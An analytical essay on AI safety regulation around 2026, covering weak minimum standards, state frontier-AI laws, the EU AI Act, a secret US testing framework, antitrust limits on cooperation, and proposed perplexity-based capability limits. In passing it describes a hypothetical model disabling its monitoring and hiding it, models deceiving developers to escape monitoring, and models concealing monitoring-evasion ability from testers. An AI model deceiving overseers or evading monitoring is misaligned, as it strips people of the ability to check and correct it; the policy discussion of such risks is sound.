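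The exemption is the stronger part of his answer. Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups that build products on Claude, because they are useful to it, but a company seeking regulatory capture would target start-ups building rival models. Those are also exempt while they remain small. A rival that grows past $500 million will have to comply, but by then it can afford to. Anthropic may still benefit if it finds the rules easier to follow than its competitors do. But a good rule can also suit the company that asked for it, so people who object to the rules would have to show that they are bad.

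Exempting small companies reduces safety, because a start-up with little revenue can still release a dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such start-ups, but it would bring back the burden on small developers. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the government help smaller businesses comply, as the workplace-safety regulator does when it pauses enforcement and advises companies on how to meet its rules.

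### When a weak rule lowers safety

A minimum standard can even make products less safe if it is low and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this could happen between an AI provider and a company that deploys its model. In the paper's scenario, the regulator first announces the minimum. The two companies then agree on how to share the revenue, the provider decides how safe to make its model, and the deploying company adds more safety before selling the product.

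Suppose that each unit of safety brings in $10,000 of revenue, which two companies share equally, and that adding *x* units costs a company $100 × *x*². Without a rule, each company adds 25 units, because the 25th costs it $4,900 and earns it $5,000, while the 26th would cost more than it earned. The product therefore has 50 units of safety.

| Minimum standard | Units the provider adds | Total safety | Provider's profit | Deploying company's profit |
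|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| 38 units, for the deploying company only | 0 | 38 | $190,000 | $45,600 |
| 49 units, for the deploying company only | 0 | 49 | $245,000 | $4,900 |
| 50 units for the provider and 100 for the finished product | 50 | 100 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

If only the deploying company has to guarantee 49 units, the provider can stop working on safety. The deploying company will make up the difference, because otherwise it would have to abandon the product and earn nothing. The provider saves $62,500 and loses only $5,000 in revenue. With these figures, any minimum between 37.5 and 50 units that binds only the deploying company reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of this simple model has some weak minimum with this effect, unless one company takes all the revenue.

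A minimum above 50 units can't backfire in this way, because the finished product then has to be safer than it was without a rule. The last row shows that a strong standard for both companies does better still, doubling safety and raising both profits. The companies couldn't have reached that result by promising it to each other, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half the revenue, and so would be tempted to do less than it had agreed. The standard is what economists call a *commitment device*, which lets each company rely on the other to do its share.

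This gives companies an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some firms openly do so. A provider that wants its rivals or customers to keep their side of a bargain can gain from a rule without shutting anyone out of the market.

The model assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product, and leaves out harm to strangers and competition between providers. In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce safety, so whether a standard can backfire depends on how the companies divide the work and the money. Where it can, a regulator has to know roughly how safe products would be without a rule. If it believed the companies in the table would reach only 30 units, it might set the minimum at 40 to improve safety, and get a product with 40 units instead of the 50 they would have reached without the rule.

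## The standards AI companies face now

Most AI safety rules in late 2026 let each company write its own standard and then require the company to follow it. That makes them a mild version of premise 5. A working standard needs clear wording, outside checks, penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, coverage of every serious competitor and a target that matches the harm. The main rules differ mostly in their checks and penalties.

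| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | State officials | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reports | A new state office | $1 million for a first violation |
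| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Much the same, plus a yearly audit | An outside auditor | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Run a system for managing AI | A certifier the company pays | Loss of the certificate |
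| US government framework | Voluntary, finished in August 2026 | Give officials early access to some models | Federal agencies | None in the framework itself |

### Three states with one template

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. It doesn't require any particular tests. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the earlier bill would have required shutdown mechanisms, extensive testing before release and incident reports within 72 hours. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a deliberate first step, meant to gather evidence for later rules.

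New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two. All three put their heaviest duties on developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The laws set clear paperwork requirements but let each company decide what safety measures to take. Suppose one developer promises to run 3,000 safety tests on every model, and another promises "appropriate testing". The first breaks the law if it runs only 2,900 tests, while the second can run 100 and argue that it complied. Developers therefore have a reason to promise less.

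Illinois's audits don't remove this problem, because the auditors will check whether companies comply "with their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) puts it. An audit would still catch a developer that ignored its published framework, which outsiders can't easily do now. But the developer hires the auditor, so the state will have to watch for the leniency that made TRUSTe's seal unreliable.

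The fines are tiny compared with AI companies' revenue and what they could gain by skipping safety tests. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. In the earlier game between two providers, skipping the tests gained a company up to $4 billion, so a $1 million fine would not change its decision even if officials caught it every time. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A violation could still cost a developer more than the fine by giving people who sue it evidence that it broke its own rules.

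Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. Leading providers are unlikely to give up that many customers to avoid publishing a framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the states have created "essentially a national framework".

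The states also sensibly target catastrophes, which customers do least to prevent. But California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if someone dies or is injured. The state also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A break-in that hurts nobody could easily fall outside the definition.

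### One incident and two deadlines

Suppose that in 2027, engineers at a large AI provider discover that a model has switched off part of its monitoring and hidden the fact, and that both California and New York count this as a critical safety incident. The company must report it to California within 15 days of discovery. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the company determining that an incident has happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

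| Day the company decides it was an incident | New York report due | California report due |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | March 4 | March 16 |
| March 6 | March 9 | March 16 |
| March 15 | March 18 | March 16 |

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but a company that investigates for two weeks before deciding whether an incident is reportable can report to New York after California. If someone is in imminent danger of death, California's limit drops to 24 hours. A developer that signed the EU's code of practice has a third timetable, which runs from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

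The second report costs little, about $20,000 if it takes lawyers and engineers 100 hours at $200 an hour. Ten incidents a year would add $200,000, or 0.04% of revenue for a company that just reaches the $500 million threshold. Inconsistency between the reports is a bigger problem. A company might tell New York on day three that the fault affected one customer, then tell California on day 15 that it affected forty, and have to explain why the first figure was wrong.

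The easiest solution is to send both states the same early report and correct it later. New York's stricter deadline would then give California officials an earlier warning too. That makes the difference in deadlines more useful than ten states each requiring their own version of the same test.

The New York rules may also change. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules. Davis Polk notes that the office can also approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives, which could reduce duplication if the federal government issues suitable ones.

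### Europe's larger fines and late technical standards

The EU AI Act gives regulators much more power. It covers any company that offers a powerful general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it doesn't exempt open-weight models that pose large-scale risks. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly revenue, which is $1.2 billion for a provider with revenue of $40 billion. The European Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

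A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act and must find another way to show that it does. The code is more detailed than the American state laws. Like them, it lets developers propose which levels of risk they consider acceptable, but under the code the Commission can challenge their proposals.

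Europe has had more trouble with its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The Act states these rules in general terms and relies on technical standards for the details. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies writing them, missed their original deadline of April 2025. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

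Delaying the duties is unfair to companies that prepared early. A bank that spent $3 million to get its loan software ready for August 2026 would gain nothing over a rival bank that waited, and it might wait too the next time a regulator announced a date. But enforcing the duties without the standards would have left both banks guessing what an inspector would accept.

AI providers already show business buyers certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard available since 2023. European standards bodies are writing a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act, so a company with the ISO certificate can't assume that it complies with European law. The ISO standard also sets no limit on harmful errors, so certification gives a provider little reason to delay an unsafe model.

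### A federal test with secret rules

The US government has no general safety law for advanced AI, but President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes its main features. Developers give the government and some trusted partners access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials decide which models the framework covers by testing how well the models can attack and defend computer systems, and they keep both the tests and the threshold secret. The order rules out using the framework as a licensing system.

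Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the voluntary testing framework arrived weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. The framework therefore targets a real but narrow external harm, and doesn't cover others such as bad medical advice or invented refund policies.

Secrecy has some justification, because a developer that knows the test questions can train its model to pass them. But the White House went much further and refused to disclose what its framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government still hadn't published it in September. Officials could keep the questions secret but publish the threshold for testing, so that a small developer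 would at least know whether the test applied to it.

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argues that keeping the framework secret helps the large companies that have read it. The preview largely left out open-source developers, and a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the text. Stan's concern is more concrete than the general charge of regulatory capture, because a start-up can't prepare for rules it isn't allowed to read.

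The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a national security risk. In June the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and it got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. Five Democratic senators objected that companies need clear rules, not instructions that keep changing. A company may fear an unpredictable penalty and still not know which safeguard to build.

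### Whether the rules have changed anything

There is little evidence that the new laws have made products safer. Leading developers published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them, so the frameworks don't prove that the law worked. It did make it harder for developers to quietly delete a framework or ignore it. California is due to publish its first yearly summary of incident reports in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many companies have reported incidents.

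SB 53 holds AI companies to the safety frameworks they write themselves. An early dispute showed how hard such standards are to enforce, because a company can use its own ambiguous wording as a defence. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied, because it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods.

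Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so the law may have encouraged companies to make weaker promises. But Anthropic gave other reasons for its decision, and OpenAI had loosened its framework before the law existed.

Direct government orders had much clearer effects. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 show that a government that controls access to the market can make a leading provider wait, but they don't show that the government stopped the right model for the right reason.

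### One federal rule in place of the states

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, November 2025) describes one attempt. Later drafts paired the override with federal duties. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours.

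A Senate draft from September would go further. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release would be a far stronger penalty than a $1 million fine. Companies would find the duty of care harder to apply, because "reasonable care" has no fixed meaning until courts or regulators define it.

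Supporters of a single federal rule include Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who argues that a patchwork of state laws is hard to enforce and uses up resources that companies could spend on safety research. A federal regulator could also draw on classified information about cyberattacks and hire specialists whom no single state could afford. A federal law would also bind a developer that managed to avoid the three states.

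Opponents reply that Congress might replace existing rules with weaker ones. The states passed three laws while Congress worked on drafts. If one state makes a mistake, the others can avoid copying it, whereas a mistake in a national rule affects everyone. A three-year override would also leave companies unsure what rules would follow, which discourages long-term investment in compliance.

The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is weaker for advanced AI than for other subjects, because the three state laws are so similar. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls them part of an emerging patchwork, and Illinois's audits are a real difference. But Lehane's own plan depends on the similarity, because he wants states to pass matching laws first so that Congress can adopt them as the national rule without starting from nothing.

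Anthropic would accept a federal law that overrides state laws only if it were at least as strong as the laws it replaced. It also wants testing to be mandatory and the government to be able to block dangerous models. Google proposes an independent body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to check voluntary audits. Anthropic's condition is the important one, given the reasoning about weak minimum standards. Any national rule saves each company some paperwork, but it makes products safer only if it requires something that companies wouldn't do anyway.

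### Companies and countries outside the rules

France tried to bring more governments and companies together in November 2026. The resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), calls for a common framework for testing advanced models and for faster warnings about serious incidents. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signers, including Britain, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the meeting.

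The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the agreement, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The agreement therefore gives little protection to a company that expects Google to release a model next month.

The declaration would also be hard to enforce against those who did sign. Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but they decide for themselves when that is. They also promise to build ways to shut their models down. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks effective enforcement. The developers' most practical promise is to publish test results in a standard format, which would help each company see whether its rivals are being careful.

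Open-weight models are even harder to cover with standards. The Paris Call mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards, and asks signers to address it while preserving the benefits of open models. A government can fine a domestic bank for using a dangerous model, but it has much less power over a foreign developer with no office or paying customers in the country.

The American framework does not cover open-weight models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that early limits on such models would leave the market to a few closed companies, and that open models help defenders find security holes. Both arguments have some merit, but a rule for closed models alone puts careful closed providers at a disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage depends on their lead over open models. A one-month safety test uses up a sixth of a six-month lead but all of a one-month lead, in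 which case attackers can download an equivalent open model on the day the test ends.

### Why rivals hesitate to agree on safety

The leading companies could agree among themselves to test for longer, without waiting for governments. But an agreement between rivals to hold back their products may break American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who prove that such an agreement harmed them can collect three times their losses.

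Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agree to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

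Courts usually weigh a technical standard's benefits against any harm to competition, so companies take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test for hacking ability than by agreeing to release nothing until June. In 2004 Congress also protected standards organisations from triple damages in antitrust cases if they notify the government of their work, but that protection doesn't cover the companies taking part.

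On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. A subscriber could argue that she pays the same $20 a month for a model that improves more slowly. But she needs to prove that the companies agreed, and speeches are weak evidence of that. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation, even when the regulation would reduce competition.

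The threat of such suits may still discourage cooperation. In the earlier game, two careful companies earn $10 billion each and two fast ones earn $5 billion each. If a company expected to lose $6 billion in court for agreeing to be careful, it would keep only $4 billion, less than the $5 billion it would earn if both companies raced.

Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let companies discuss safety with each other. Altman thinks safety work doesn't have to wait for one. Critics fear that companies would use a waiver to limit competition, which is why Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

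Antitrust guidance would clarify what the government considers lawful, without excusing a conspiracy to raise prices. Private customers could still sue, though an exemption passed by Congress could prevent that. A compulsory standard would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies can each obey a law without making an agreement with one another.

### A shared limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a much more ambitious standard. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on the capabilities of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety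 techniques and human abilities improve. The essay also argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they couldn't understand it.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) described the proposal as a call for all AI labs to agree. To check such an agreement, the labs would need a common measure of capability. Earlier that month, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of writing.

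loss = the average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If a model always gives that piece a probability of one in ten, its loss is 2.30 and its perplexity is 10. If it improves to one in eight, its loss falls to 2.08 and its perplexity to 8. Lower numbers mean better prediction, so a limit would be a level that no company could go below.

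Perplexity has some advantages over a limit on computing power. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can build a better model with the same computers, and its perplexity would reflect the improvement. OpenAI has also published its own figures, even though they help competitors see where it stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing so and called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. For a fair comparison, companies would have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

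Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's proposal on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast a model's strength, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

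First, it misses whatever a model learns from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

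Companies could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a developer could, with almost no downside, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. An inspector who saw only the loss would conclude that the company had kept its promise.

His third objection is that a limit could make AI less safe. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that pursues something its developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

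Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the best scores would normally rise by 20 points a year, they would still rise by about 10 under the limit. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, especially once companies have a reason to focus on improvements the limit doesn't cover.

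Kaplan's first objection doesn't make the measure useless, because a rule that halved the speed of progress would still give safety researchers more time. His second is more damaging, because a limit that companies can evade for almost nothing would mainly restrain the honest ones. Alongside loss, he proposes tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers both companies describe but harder to check. For example, a model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability from a tester.
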